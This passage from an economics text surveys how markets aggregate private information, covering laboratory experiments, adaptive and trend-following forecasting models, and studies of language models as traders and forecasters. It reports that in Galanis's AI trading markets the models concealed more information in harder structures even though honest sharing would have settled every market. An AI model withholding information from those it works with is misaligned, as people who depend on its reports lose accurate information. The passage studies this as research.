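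Seven groups of participants each played ten rounds, and the correct contract had the highest final price in 52 of the 70 markets. This happened in 23 of 35 markets in the first five rounds and 29 of 35 in the last five. The four prices should add up to 100, since exactly one contract pays, but at the end of trading their sum averaged 216 in the early rounds and 119 in the later ones.

Picking the right contract is a lenient test. On a scale where −25 means prices match the prior-information model and 25 means they match rational expectations, the later rounds averaged only 5. The average was 0, halfway between the models, when all groups had the same label, and 7 when one group differed. Choo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two situations and concluded that markets can cope with the harder inference. But all groups had the same label in only ten of the later markets,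 too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

Traders also guessed the answer after each market closed. In the later rounds, 29% of the guesses were still wrong, though the right contract usually had the highest price. Choo and colleagues see this as support for the view that a few skilled marginal traders can set an accurate price while others remain confused. Twenty of the 84 participants guessed correctly in at least nine rounds. They earned about a third more than the rest and bought at prices closer to the correct ones. There was weaker evidence that they moved prices in the right direction, since 65% of their purchases did so, compared with 61% of everyone else's.

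### Separable securities and AI traders

With some contracts, even perfect reasoners may be unable to learn each other's information from the price. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin and see only their own result, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whichever result they see, each thinks a match is 50% likely. At a price of 50 cents, neither wants to trade and neither learns anything, although their two results together would show whether the coins match.

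A security is separable if no combination of starting beliefs and price makes every trader's expected value equal the price in every state still considered possible, while the security's actual value differs from that price in at least one of those states. A theorem that Galanis takes from earlier work guarantees that, for separable securities, the market aggregates traders' information in every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no trader can gain by changing only her own strategy. The theorem holds for any starting price and however far ahead traders plan, but it assumes full rationality and an unlimited number of trades.

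Galanis tested whether AI models behave this way. Three models took turns trading a contract that paid £1 if the answer to a question was "yes". There were three underlying signals, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and together they determined the answer. The traders dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade:

price of "yes" = e^(0.01*Y*) / [e^(0.01*Y*) + e^(0.01*N*)]

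Here *Y* and *N* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares outstanding. Starting from 0.5, a purchase of about 110 "yes" shares raises the price to 0.75. A trader maximizes the expected profit from her current trade by trading until the price equals her own belief, so the others can infer an ideal trader's belief exactly from the price after she trades. Galanis's prompts listed how far various trades would move the price so that the models didn't have to calculate it.

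Galanis used four structures, all with separable contracts. The table shows the prices that ideal traders would set in their first three turns and the median final probability that the AI markets assigned to the right answer.

| Structure | Each trader sees | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Ideal prices | Median probability on right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Near 1 |
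| Medium | One signal | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Near 1 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two traders' signals | Exactly two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The very hard structure gives traders the same kind of information as the X and O experiment. The first trader sees two "yes" signals and sets the price at 0.5. If she had seen two "no" signals, she would have known the contract was worthless and set the price near 0, so everyone learns that the second and third signals are not both "no". The second trader also sees two "yes" signals and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third signal had been "no", he could have worked out his own signal from the first trader's price, and he would have moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader can therefore infer that hers is "yes". She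 sees that the other two are also "yes", so she knows the contract pays nothing.

The results come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two open-weight families. Theory predicted success in all four structures, but the typical market in the very hard structure was no better than a coin toss. Many markets in the simpler structures also failed, which the medians don't show. Only 68.5% of the easy markets ended within ten points of the right answer.

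More capable teams made fewer extreme errors. Letting the traders post public comments did not help, though sharing their signals honestly would have settled every market. The models' comments were usually much shorter than their private notes, and the models concealed more in the harder structures. The very hard structure is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. When asked separately, the models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately, but Galanis found no sign in their comments or notes that any of them recognised it while trading.

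In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than January's in the first three structures but not in the fourth, where 16.7% of markets ended within ten points of the right answer, compared with 18.7% in January. However, they were confidently wrong much less often. The share of very hard markets that ended within ten points of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, and the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66%.

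### Does limited depth of reasoning explain the failures?

Galanis attributes the pattern to limits on traders' depth of interactive reasoning, the number of steps of "she thinks that he thinks" that they can follow. Experiments with simple games suggest that most people manage no more than two. In one estimate that Galanis cites, 93% of participants chose rationally given their beliefs, but only 44% passed the test for the third level and 22% the test for the fourth. The third level requires participants to expect that others are rational and that those others expect the same.

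The results for the stronger models fit this explanation well, given what the last trader has to infer. In the medium structure she has nothing to infer, because her own signal is "no" and the contract pays only if all three signals are "yes". Her success there is therefore little evidence that she can read a price.

| Structure | What the last trader must infer | Within ten points of the right answer, January (four most capable teams) | Within ten points, April |
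|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Nothing | 86.8% | 100% |
| Easy | At least one other signal is "yes" | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Hard | Both other signals are "yes" | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | What the second trader learned from the first | 22.2% | 16.7% |

But the hard structure requires only shallow reasoning. Anyone with a "no" signal would know the contract was worthless and push the price close to zero, so the last trader only has to notice that neither of the others did so. This takes a single step of reasoning, repeated for two people, yet almost half of the April markets fell short. Plott and Sunder's certificate also takes at most two steps, which most people can manage in simple games, but the replication with a single certificate still failed.

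A trader may also have good reason to distrust what she sees. She can infer that nobody knows "not 50" only if a person with that clue would certainly have bid more than 270. In the first five rounds of Choo and colleagues' experiment, 19% of purchases were at prices above 100, the most that any contract could pay. A trader who has watched people do that should hesitate to draw precise conclusions from their behaviour. Trades that did not happen are the hardest to interpret, since traders may fail to buy because they know something, are busy with another contract, or have not thought about it. In the very hard structure, the ideal second trader does not trade, so the third trader cannot distinguish her from one who has understood nothing. If the third trader suspects that the second has understood nothing, it is sensible to leave the price near 0.5.

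Distrust of others would also help explain why the form of the market matters so much. Corgnet and colleagues drew traders from the same pool of students and gave them the same kind of clues in both their failed and successful markets. With equal payoffs and a contract for each state, traders can learn from what others buy, which is easier to interpret than what they don't buy. Repetition can also help, because a trader who has seen an idle contract go with a certain outcome several times can use the pattern without working out the reason for it. Galanis's models had no such practice. They did no better in a further 1,728 markets after he told them which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the earlier ones, but that advice did not show them how particular price movements related to outcomes.

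An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people or AI models trade with programs that they know to reason perfectly. If a trader still left the price at 0.5, the others' mistakes could not be the reason.

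## Adaptive expectations: forecasting from past prices

A trader can also follow prices closely without asking what they reveal about other people's information. She may only want to know what the price will be next, and judge that from what it has been. Under adaptive expectations, she corrects each forecast by a fixed fraction *w* of her last error:

new forecast = old forecast + *w* × (last price − old forecast)

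If she forecast 50, the price was 60 and *w* is 0.5, her next forecast is 55. Her old forecast came from earlier prices in the same way, so the rule amounts to a weighted average of all past prices:

forecast = *w* × last price + *w*(1 − *w*) × the price before + *w*(1 − *w*)² × the price before that + …

With *w* = 0.5 the weights are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. With *w* = 0.2 they start at 20% and decline more slowly, so old prices matter for longer.

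At *w* = 1 the forecast is the last price, which economists call naive forecasting. Trend-followers expect the latest change to continue, at least in part. After prices of 50 and 60, a naive forecaster expects 60, and a trend-follower who projects the full change expects 70. An adaptive forecast is an average of past prices, so it is never above the highest of them or below the lowest.

Bayesian learning about a fixed quantity also differs in that the weight on each new observation shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose someone sees the 100 signals of the running example one at a time. Bayes' rule gives the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the last 1/101, and the final estimate is off by about 1. With *w* fixed at 0.5, the latest signal always gets half the weight and the early ones soon count for almost nothing, so the typical error stays near 5.8 however many signals arrive.

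### When a fixed weight is best

Forgetting is sensible if the quantity itself keeps moving. Milton Friedman assumed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income with the adaptive rule, and justified it only informally. The economist John Muth later worked out when the rule would give the best possible forecast. As QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, an online lecture, explains, the series must be the sum of a hidden level that takes a random step each period and temporary noise. The forecaster can't tell a lasting step from passing noise, so she moves part of the way towards each new observation. The best weight satisfies

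*w*²/(1 − *w*) = variance of the steps / variance of the noise

In QuantEcon's example, the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, which gives *w* = 0.18. If the two standard deviations were equal, *w* would be 0.62. Bayesian learning settles into the adaptive rule in this setting because old observations go out of date as fast as new ones come in.

A market price depends on traders' forecasts, whereas a consumer's income depends little on what the consumer expects it to be. The effect of the adaptive rule on a market therefore depends on whether higher forecasts raise or lower the price.

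### A crop market

Phillip Cagan introduced the rule into economics to study hyperinflation, according to Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*. Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, applied it to farming. Farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. If they expect a high price they plant more, and the large harvest drives the price down. This is negative feedback:

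price = *a* − *b* × forecast

Take *a* = 150 and *b* = 1.5. If all farmers forecast 60, the price is 60 and the forecast comes true. If they forecast 64, the price is 54. Putting this price into the adaptive rule shows how the forecast's distance from 60 changes:

next gap = [1 − *w*(1 + *b*)] × current gap

The gap shrinks only if the number in square brackets is between −1 and 1, so *w* must be below 2/(1 + *b*), which is 0.8 here. The table shows the first four prices after an initial forecast of 64.

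| *w* | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 69 | 46.5 | 80.3 |
| 0.8 | 54 | 66 | 54 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 54 | 57 | 58.5 | 59.3 |

If farmers naively expect last season's price to repeat, the price swings grow every season. The price gets close to 60 within three seasons if they instead adjust their forecasts by only half of each error. If *b* is below 1, even naive forecasts converge.

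The rule made stable markets easier to explain, but it did not guarantee them. Nerlove estimated the relevant quantities for American cotton, corn and wheat from 1909 to 1932. Cotton and corn appeared stable, but wheat did not. Poitras recounts that Nerlove found the wheat result hard to believe and suggested that wheat might be unstable only within a certain range of prices.

### Muth's objection

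In the first row of the table, farmers who expect a high price always get a low one, and those who expect a low price always get a high one. Any farmer who noticed could profit by planting when her neighbours did not. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, argued that such errors can't persist, because somebody with a better forecast could profit by storing the crop, running a farm or selling the forecast. He proposed instead that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". If bad weather affects only one harvest, the theory's prediction is 60 every year, whatever last year's price was.

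Muth's theory sometimes allows averaging past prices. When he assumed that every shock to supply is permanent, as with a new farming technique, the rational forecast was the adaptive rule with *w* = 1/(1 + *b*). In the crop market, this weight is 0.4, which removes the initial error in one step. The objection applies to a farmer who keeps the same *w* regardless of how her market works. Edwin Mills also objected in 1961 that a rational person would not keep using a rule that experience plainly contradicts. Nerlove replied that adaptive expectations are also rational, and the market always stable, if a constant fraction of each past shock lingers. But Poitras reports that Nerlove conceded the rule was unsatisfactory in general.

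Muth also had some evidence. In surveys, firms' forecasts were positively related to what later happened. The cobweb model, as the crop market model above is usually called, normally implies a negative relation. Farmers' average forecasts were much more accurate than simple extrapolation. Price cycles in hogs and cattle were also longer than the cobweb model predicted, though Muth warned that lasting shocks could lengthen them.

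Individual farmers' mistakes have a negligible effect on the price as long as they are not strongly correlated with one another. This condition is much harder to meet in a market where forecasts are self-fulfilling.

### An asset market

Suppose an asset pays a dividend of 3 each period and a safe investment earns 5%. A buyer will pay today what next period's price plus the dividend is worth to her now:

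price = (forecast + 3)/1.05

The fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. A higher forecast now raises the price, which is positive feedback. If everyone forecasts 90, the price is 88.6. Under the adaptive rule,

next gap = [1 − *w*(1 − 1/1.05)] × current gap

The number in brackets is between 0 and 1 for every *w* up to 1, so the price always converges, but very slowly. At *w* = 1 the gap shrinks by less than 5% a period and takes about 14 periods to halve. Lowering *w* calmed the crop market, but here it only delays the correction. The gap takes 29 periods to halve at *w* = 0.5 and 72 at *w* = 0.2.

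When the price is 88.6, traders have little reason to notice that they have overvalued the asset by nearly half, because their forecast of 90 missed by only 1.4. At *w* = 0.5, the price is still 74.2 after another 29 periods, and the forecast misses by 0.7. An asset price can therefore stay far from the fundamental value for a long time, even while it moves toward that value and everyone forecasts it well.

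### The two markets in the laboratory

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly. Earlier experiments had asked for forecasts one period ahead in crop markets and two periods ahead in asset markets, so nobody could be sure which difference mattered. This time only the sign differed:

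negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

The second is the asset market above, since 20/21 equals 1/1.05. Both prices have an equilibrium of 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), an early report on the experiment, describes sessions held in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 people, mostly students. They formed six negative-feedback and seven positive-feedback markets of six forecasters each. Each person made 50 forecasts and earned more money for more accurate ones. They had a verbal description of their market and saw past prices and their own forecasts, but not the equations or anyone else's forecasts.

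With negative feedback, prices usually settled near 60 well before the tenth period. They would have taken much longer under naive forecasting, because at this slope each period's gap between the price and 60 is 95% as large as the one before, with the opposite sign. The adaptive rule with *w* = 0.5, which averages the last price with the forecaster's own last forecast, removes almost all of the gap in one step. In the market that Heemeijer and colleagues examined most closely, most forecasters seem to have switched to an average like this by the third period.

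With positive feedback, the six forecasts were close together after about one period, but the price drifted slowly around 60 and in two markets stayed mostly above it. Earnings were still close to the maximum in almost every market of both kinds, because small errors carried small penalties. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and an error of 1.4, like that of the traders who forecast 90, reduced this by only about 54. A trader who knew the fundamental value and forecast 60 while the other five forecast 90 would have earned nothing, because the price would have been 83.8 and any error above 7 earned no points.

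Muth's condition fails in such a market because the forecasters were all wrong about the fundamental value in the same direction at the same time. Heemeijer and colleagues also split the squared forecasting errors into a part shared by the whole group and a part that reflected disagreement. The shared part averaged more than 60% for both kinds of feedback, but this figure overstates shared mistakes because it includes random noise that nobody could have predicted. The closely matched forecasts far from the fundamental value of 60 are better evidence of shared mistakes.

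Adaptive expectations do not fully explain the positive-feedback markets either. Under that rule the price would approach 60 from one side and cross it only through noise, but most of these prices swung back and forth across it. The estimated forecasting rules explain the swings. Participants added on average about two-thirds of the last price change to their forecasts under positive feedback, and nothing under negative feedback. People apparently adopted whichever habit was rewarded in their market. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), which draws on 18 such experiments, reports that this contrast between the two kinds of feedback is typical.

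### Language models as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* Six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 periods, with nearly the same instructions as the students. Each copy always received the full price history, and the researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers it also received.

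When given three earlier answers and run at the most random setting, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods to settle near 60 under negative feedback, a little longer than people. GPT-3.5 took about 25, and its price swung back and forth, as expected from forecasters who stay close to the last price. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and did not converge. Both models followed trends under positive feedback and largely ignored them under negative feedback, as people did. The copies differed from one another less than people did.

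Memory affected the results more than randomness did. When GPT-4 could reread only its latest answer, its prices did not converge under either kind of feedback, so the resemblance to people depends partly on the settings the researchers chose. The models' explanations did not always match their forecasts. One long price rise under GPT-3.5 ended after a copy of the model wrote that it expected a further rise and then entered a forecast 2.5 below its previous one.

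Newer models vary more. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them in a similar asset market that required forecasts two periods ahead. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the fundamental value of 60. Some frontier models settled on it, while other models produced bubbles much like those of human groups.

### Forecasts by people who also trade

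Participants in these experiments only made forecasts, which a formula turned into a price. Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair (2007), in *Traders' Expectations in Asset Markets*, instead collected forecasts from people who also traded with their own experimental money. Carlé, Lahav and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneity of Beliefs and Trade in Experimental Asset Markets*, describe the design and reanalyse the data. There were six sessions, usually with nine traders and four markets in a row. Each market lasted 15 periods. A share paid a random dividend averaging 12 per period, so its fundamental value began at 180 and fell by 12 every period. Traders had a table of these values. Before each round of trading, they predicted the price in that period and in every remaining one, and they earned money for accurate predictions.

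Haruvy and colleagues found that traders based their predictions mainly on past trends, in the current market and in earlier ones. They call such beliefs adaptive, using the term to cover projecting a trend as well as the fixed-fraction rule. Most first-time traders did not foresee that the price would fall. Experienced traders expected a fall, but typically later than it came. Afik and Lahav (2015), in *Thinking near and far*, found that traders relied on earlier markets at first and gradually shifted towards current trends.

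In the first market, 61% of predictions for the coming period were too low, as expected when forecasts lag behind a rising price. Predictions for later periods were too high about three times as often as they were too low. The more optimistic traders bought from the less optimistic, and almost every trader bid more when she expected a higher price.

A trader who predicts a price above the fundamental value may be right, since others may well pay it. But over the four markets, according to Carlé and colleagues, the average prediction approached the fundamental value only after the price had. Traders had a table of the fundamental values from the start, but they waited for prices to confirm those values before predicting them.

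### What happens to private signals

The traders in these markets had no private signals, so the results aren't direct evidence of how adaptive forecasting affects aggregation. The running example gives an idea of the effect. The price starts at 50, the 100 signals average 70 and the fundamental value is 69.8. Because the interest rate is zero and the asset pays nothing until the end, the price settles at the traders' average forecast.

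Suppose each trader gives 80% of the weight to the last price and 20% to her own signal. The price rises from 50 to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54. Cursed traders, who gave their signals half the weight, raised it to 60. Because the weights add up to one, giving more weight to the past price leaves less for the signal.

The price would also be 54 if a fifth of the traders relied entirely on their signals and the rest expected the last price to continue. Muth similarly found that a market in which only some firms have the latest news behaves like one in which every firm has it but gives it too little weight. The price alone therefore can't show whether all traders are slow to use their information or most of them have none.

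Later prices depend on whether traders use their signals again. If they do, the price rises to 57.2, then 59.8, and comes within a point of 70 after 14 periods. The price reflects the information late, which matters most when the value keeps changing. If the value rose by 1 every period and the signals rose with it, the price would eventually stay 4 points below the value.

If traders instead treat a signal as already priced in once they have acted on it, they forecast 54 from then on and the price stays at 54. The price then reflects 4 of the 19.8 points that the signals justify, and there is no dividend or interest to move it towards the fundamental value. Every forecast now matches the price, so traders following the adaptive rule don't revise their forecasts.

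## Trend-following and switching between forecasting rules

In the last example the price stopped at 54, well short of 69.8. A trend-follower who has seen it rise from 50 to 54 expects the rise to continue:

forecast = last price + *g* × (last price − price before)

Suppose the price has just risen from 50 to 54, and a trend-follower projects a share *g* of that change forward. She expects 56 if *g* = 0.5 and 58 if *g* = 1. Goldbaum (2013), in *Learning and Adaptation as a Source of Market Failure*, describes this as a common way to model trend-followers. The usual alternative is a fundamental trader, who expects the price to move back towards the fundamental value.

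Suppose all 100 traders forecast this way after the first rise and stop using their signals. The price then equals their forecast, and each price change is *g* times the one before.

| *g* | Price 1 | Price 2 | Price 3 | Price 4 | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 56 | 57 | 57.5 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 54 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 90 |
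| 1 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 66 | No limit |

At *g* = 0.8, trend-following corrects the underreaction almost perfectly. The first price rise reflected a fifth of the news, and the later rises add up to the other four-fifths. But traders who look only at prices can't know how much of the news the first rise reflected. If the price had gone straight to 69.8, the same rule would have carried it on to 149, whereas under adaptive forecasting it would not have gone past 69.8.

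Dividends limit the damage from trend-following. In the previous section's asset market, the dividend is 3, the interest rate is 5% and the fundamental value is 60. If the first two prices are 50 and 52 and everyone expects the latest price change to repeat in full (*g* = 1), the price passes 60 in the sixth period, peaks at 69.4 in the twelfth and is back below 60 in the twentieth. Under naive forecasting, the fastest of the adaptive rules in this market, the price would be only 55.1 in the twelfth period and would never cross 60. Above 60, a dividend of 3 is less than the interest a buyer gives up, so each price falls slightly short of the forecast, and these shortfalls gradually reverse the trend. The swings die out if *g* is below 1.05 and grow if it is above.

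### Slow news and momentum traders

Trend-following pays only if price changes tend to continue. *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets* (Hong and Stein, 1999) showed how private news that spreads slowly can cause such trends, and what happens when other traders try to profit from them.

Hong and Stein's model has two types of trader. "Newswatchers" receive private news about the asset's eventual payoff and, like fully cursed traders, infer nothing from prices. "Momentum traders" receive no news and trade only on the latest price change. To make news spread gradually, Hong and Stein divide the newswatchers into equal groups, say twelve, and each piece of news into twelve parts. Each group sees a different part in the first month and one more part each month after that, until every group has seen all twelve.

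When newswatchers are the only traders, news worth $12 raises the price by $1 a month for twelve months. The price adjusts slowly but never overshoots. If newswatchers also learned from prices, the price would rise by the full $12 at once, as in Grossman's model.

Momentum traders notice that rises tend to continue. Each month a new generation of them buys in proportion to the last price change, holds for a fixed time, here twelve months, and then sells. The newswatchers take the other side of these trades without asking why anyone wants to buy. The price becomes

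price = newswatchers' valuation + φ × (price rise over the twelve months to last month)

where φ measures how strongly momentum traders respond. It can't be zero, because price changes would then be predictable and somebody would gain by trading on them. In Hong and Stein's baseline case it works out at about 0.26. The table follows the price after $12 of good news.

| Month | Rise with newswatchers only | Rise with momentum traders |
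|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1.0 |
| 4 | $4 | $4.9 |
| 7 | $7 | $9.0 |
| 10 | $10 | $13.0 |
| 13 | $12 | $16.1 |
| 19 | $12 | $13.7 |
| 25 | $12 | $10.8 |

For the first nine months, momentum traders bring the price closer to the right level. By the tenth month the price is too high, and at the peak it has risen 34% more than the news justifies. Then the early buyers sell, the price drops below the right level, and it settles after a few smaller swings.

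Momentum traders who buy soon after the news make money at the expense of those who buy late. A momentum trader would like to buy early, but she sees only that the price went up last month. She can't tell whether news or earlier momentum traders caused the rise. Her strategy is still profitable on average, unless momentum traders are so tolerant of risk that they compete the profit away.

Momentum traders can therefore help or harm aggregation, depending on how much they trade. As Hong and Stein increased these traders' risk tolerance, which has the same effect as adding more of them, the typical pricing error first fell and then rose. The overshooting also depends on how simple the strategy is. Hong and Stein suspect many of their results would disappear if momentum traders could weigh a long series of past price changes instead of one.

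Returns on real shares tend to continue in the same direction over three to twelve months, and shares that have done worst over five years tend to do well over the next five. These facts fit the model, but Hong and Stein built it to explain them, so they are not an independent test. Some economists attribute the long-run reversals to differences in risk.

### Choosing a rule by its recent profit

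Hong and Stein's traders keep their rule whatever it earns. *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) lets traders switch rules. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) gives a version with two rules and an interest rate of 10%. The fundamental rule predicts that the price will return to the fundamental value. It costs 1 per period because it requires research. The trend rule is free and predicts that the gap between the price and the fundamental value will be 20% larger than it last was. This rule extrapolates the gap instead of the latest price change, but it too pushes the price away from the fundamental value.

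After each period traders compare what the rules earned, net of costs, and choose again:

share using a rule = e^(*β* × its last profit) / sum of the same term over all rules

The parameter *β*, called the intensity of choice, measures how strongly traders respond to differences in profit. If one of two rules earned one unit more profit than the other, 50% of traders choose it when *β* is 0, 73% when *β* is 1 and 95% when *β* is 3.

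Only the trend-followers expect a gap, so the price follows

next gap = share of trend-followers × (1.2/1.1) × current gap

The gap between the price and the fundamental value shrinks unless trend-followers make up more than 11/12 of the market. When the gap is small, the trend rule and the fundamental rule give nearly the same forecast and earn nearly the same from trading, so trend-followers come out ahead by the cost they avoid by not using the fundamental rule. When *β* is low, traders respond weakly to differences in profit. This advantage then attracts too few of them to push trend-followers above the 11/12 share, and the price returns to the fundamental value after any small disturbance.

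Once *β* exceeds about 2.4, more than 11/12 of traders use the trend rule when the price is near the fundamental value, and the price moves away from that value. As the gap widens, the fundamental rule becomes more profitable and draws some traders back, so the price settles at a constant distance above or below the fundamental value. Once *β* exceeds about 3.3, the price cycles around one of those two levels, and at still higher values of *β* it fluctuates chaotically. With a little outside noise, the price can also jump from overpricing to underpricing.

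Traders who respond more strongly to profit are in one sense more rational, but here they make the price less accurate. When the price is nearly right, an accurate forecast is not worth paying for, so fewer traders pay for it, and when too few do, the price becomes inaccurate. Grossman and Stiglitz had found a similar conflict in the market for private signals.

The same mechanism weakens Muth's objection to models with naive farmers, which is that somebody could profit from a better forecast. In an earlier model by Brock and Hommes, farmers can buy a perfect price forecast or use last season's price for free. When the price is near equilibrium, few farmers buy the forecast, so the price swings grow. Once the errors from using last season's price cost more than the perfect forecast, most farmers buy the forecast, the swings collapse, and most farmers stop buying it.

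The result does not depend on costs. Hommes also describes a market where traders who use the fundamental rule pay nothing for it and compete with permanent optimists and permanent pessimists. When *β* is high enough, the price cycles, and in the extreme case all three groups earn the same on average, so the fundamental traders never drive the others out.

All the traders in these asset markets know the fundamental value and disagree only about whether the price will return to it. The model explains how a market can misprice an asset whose value is common knowledge. Traders have no private signals, either in the model or in the experiments that test its ideas.

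### Bubbles among six forecasters

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments*, asked groups of six people to forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The average dividend and interest rate were the same as before, so the fundamental value was again 60, and participants knew enough to calculate it themselves. The experiment therefore tests whether the price converges to a value that each participant can compute. This is a much easier task for a market than pooling private signals.

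Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods in a row. By that definition, bubbles formed in five of the six markets. The highest price in each market averaged nearly 800 across all six. A typical bubble took about 16 periods to reach its peak and about three to lose half its height.

These prices went much further than those in Heemeijer and colleagues' positive-feedback markets. One likely reason is that participants here had to forecast the next period's price before they learned the current one, so a trend-follower adds the latest change twice. Starting from prices of 50 and 52, fully projecting the trend took the price to a peak of 69.4 in the one-period market above. When participants forecast two periods ahead, it takes the price to 108 in the sixth period and past 700 in the tenth.

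A ceiling of 1,000 on forecasts stopped the rise, and participants discovered it only when they tried to exceed it. Once the price stops rising, trend-followers have no upward trend to extrapolate, and the dividend is far too small to justify the price.

A bubble can be consistent with rational expectations. If the price's gap above 60 grows by exactly 5% a period, the capital gain makes up for the low dividend, and everyone who expects the rise is right. In four of the five human bubbles, the gap grew significantly faster than that. Hommes and colleagues attributed the bubbles to trend-chasing and found that group members tended to settle on a common forecasting strategy.

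Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes (2012) modeled forecasts in experiments like this one as switching between rules. Saxena and colleagues explain that forecasters in such a model choose among several simple rules, and a rule gains users when it has recently done better than the others. Positive feedback makes this switching self-reinforcing. If a few rising prices make the trend rule look accurate, more people adopt it, their higher forecasts raise the price, and the rule looks accurate again. In an earlier experiment of the same type, one participant forecast the fundamental value for four periods, then gave up and followed the trend.

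### The same market with language models

Saxena and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment with language models in place of people. They first ran markets in which all six forecasters were copies of one model.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |
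| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma, Qwen2.5, OLMO-Instruct, two small models based on DeepSeek's R1 |

Bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability. To produce a bubble, a forecaster has to project an accelerating trend and make extreme predictions, but not be capable enough to work out the fundamental value and rely on it. Of all the models, Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results, although its bubbles grew faster and took longer to burst. It stopped producing bubbles when its reasoning was switched off.

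Some models may have encountered the experiment in their training data. When asked, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could identify it from the instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which it had not been given. Prior knowledge could have helped some models settle on 60, but it can't be the whole explanation, since o3 identified the experiment and still produced a bubble every time.

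The researchers then put six models in one market and ran it 50 times. On their own, two of the six always produced bubbles, two priced the asset at or near 60, and two did neither. Together, the six produced bubbles in 52% of the runs. In 12% of the runs, the price was fairly calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed.

The two models that had priced the asset correctly among copies of themselves must have changed their behaviour, because the price rose well beyond 650 and could not have gone much above that if they had kept forecasting 60. Saxena and colleagues examined the change more closely by placing one such model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend.

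They were right to do so, because here too a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the other five are far above it. Gemini 3 Flash adapted better. It tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned an average of 536 points a period out of a possible 1,300, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. But it also made the bubbles sharper, so a participant who knows the fundamental value does not necessarily pull the price towards it. The bubbles took 6.1 periods to peak with Gemini in the group, compared with 6.6 among six copies of Qwen3-14B and 9.2 with GPT-5 Mini in the group.

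*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result with older models. The models traded shares for 30 periods instead of only forecasting. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1, cash earned 5%, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so the fundamental value was 14 throughout. The experiment ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market.

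With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o as the traders, the price was typically within 1 of the fundamental value of 14. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically off by about 21. But Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, the price under GPT-3.5 kept rising without a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. Still, the price was typically off by only about 4 with Grok-2 and 5 with GPT-3.5. When Henning and colleagues mixed all six models, two of three markets stayed near 14 and the third had a bubble, with a lower peak than in human markets.

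The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price of at least five times the fundamental value, and the errors Henning and colleagues report for single-model markets would hardly count as bubbles by that definition. Traders in Henning and colleagues' markets also had a guaranteed final payment of 14 to base their prices on, whereas Saxena and colleagues' forecasters had no stated final value. But the guarantee did not keep human traders near 14, so the models must also have contributed to the better prices in Henning and colleagues' markets. Three mixed markets are too few to show how often bubbles would form.

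### Switching between private signals and the price

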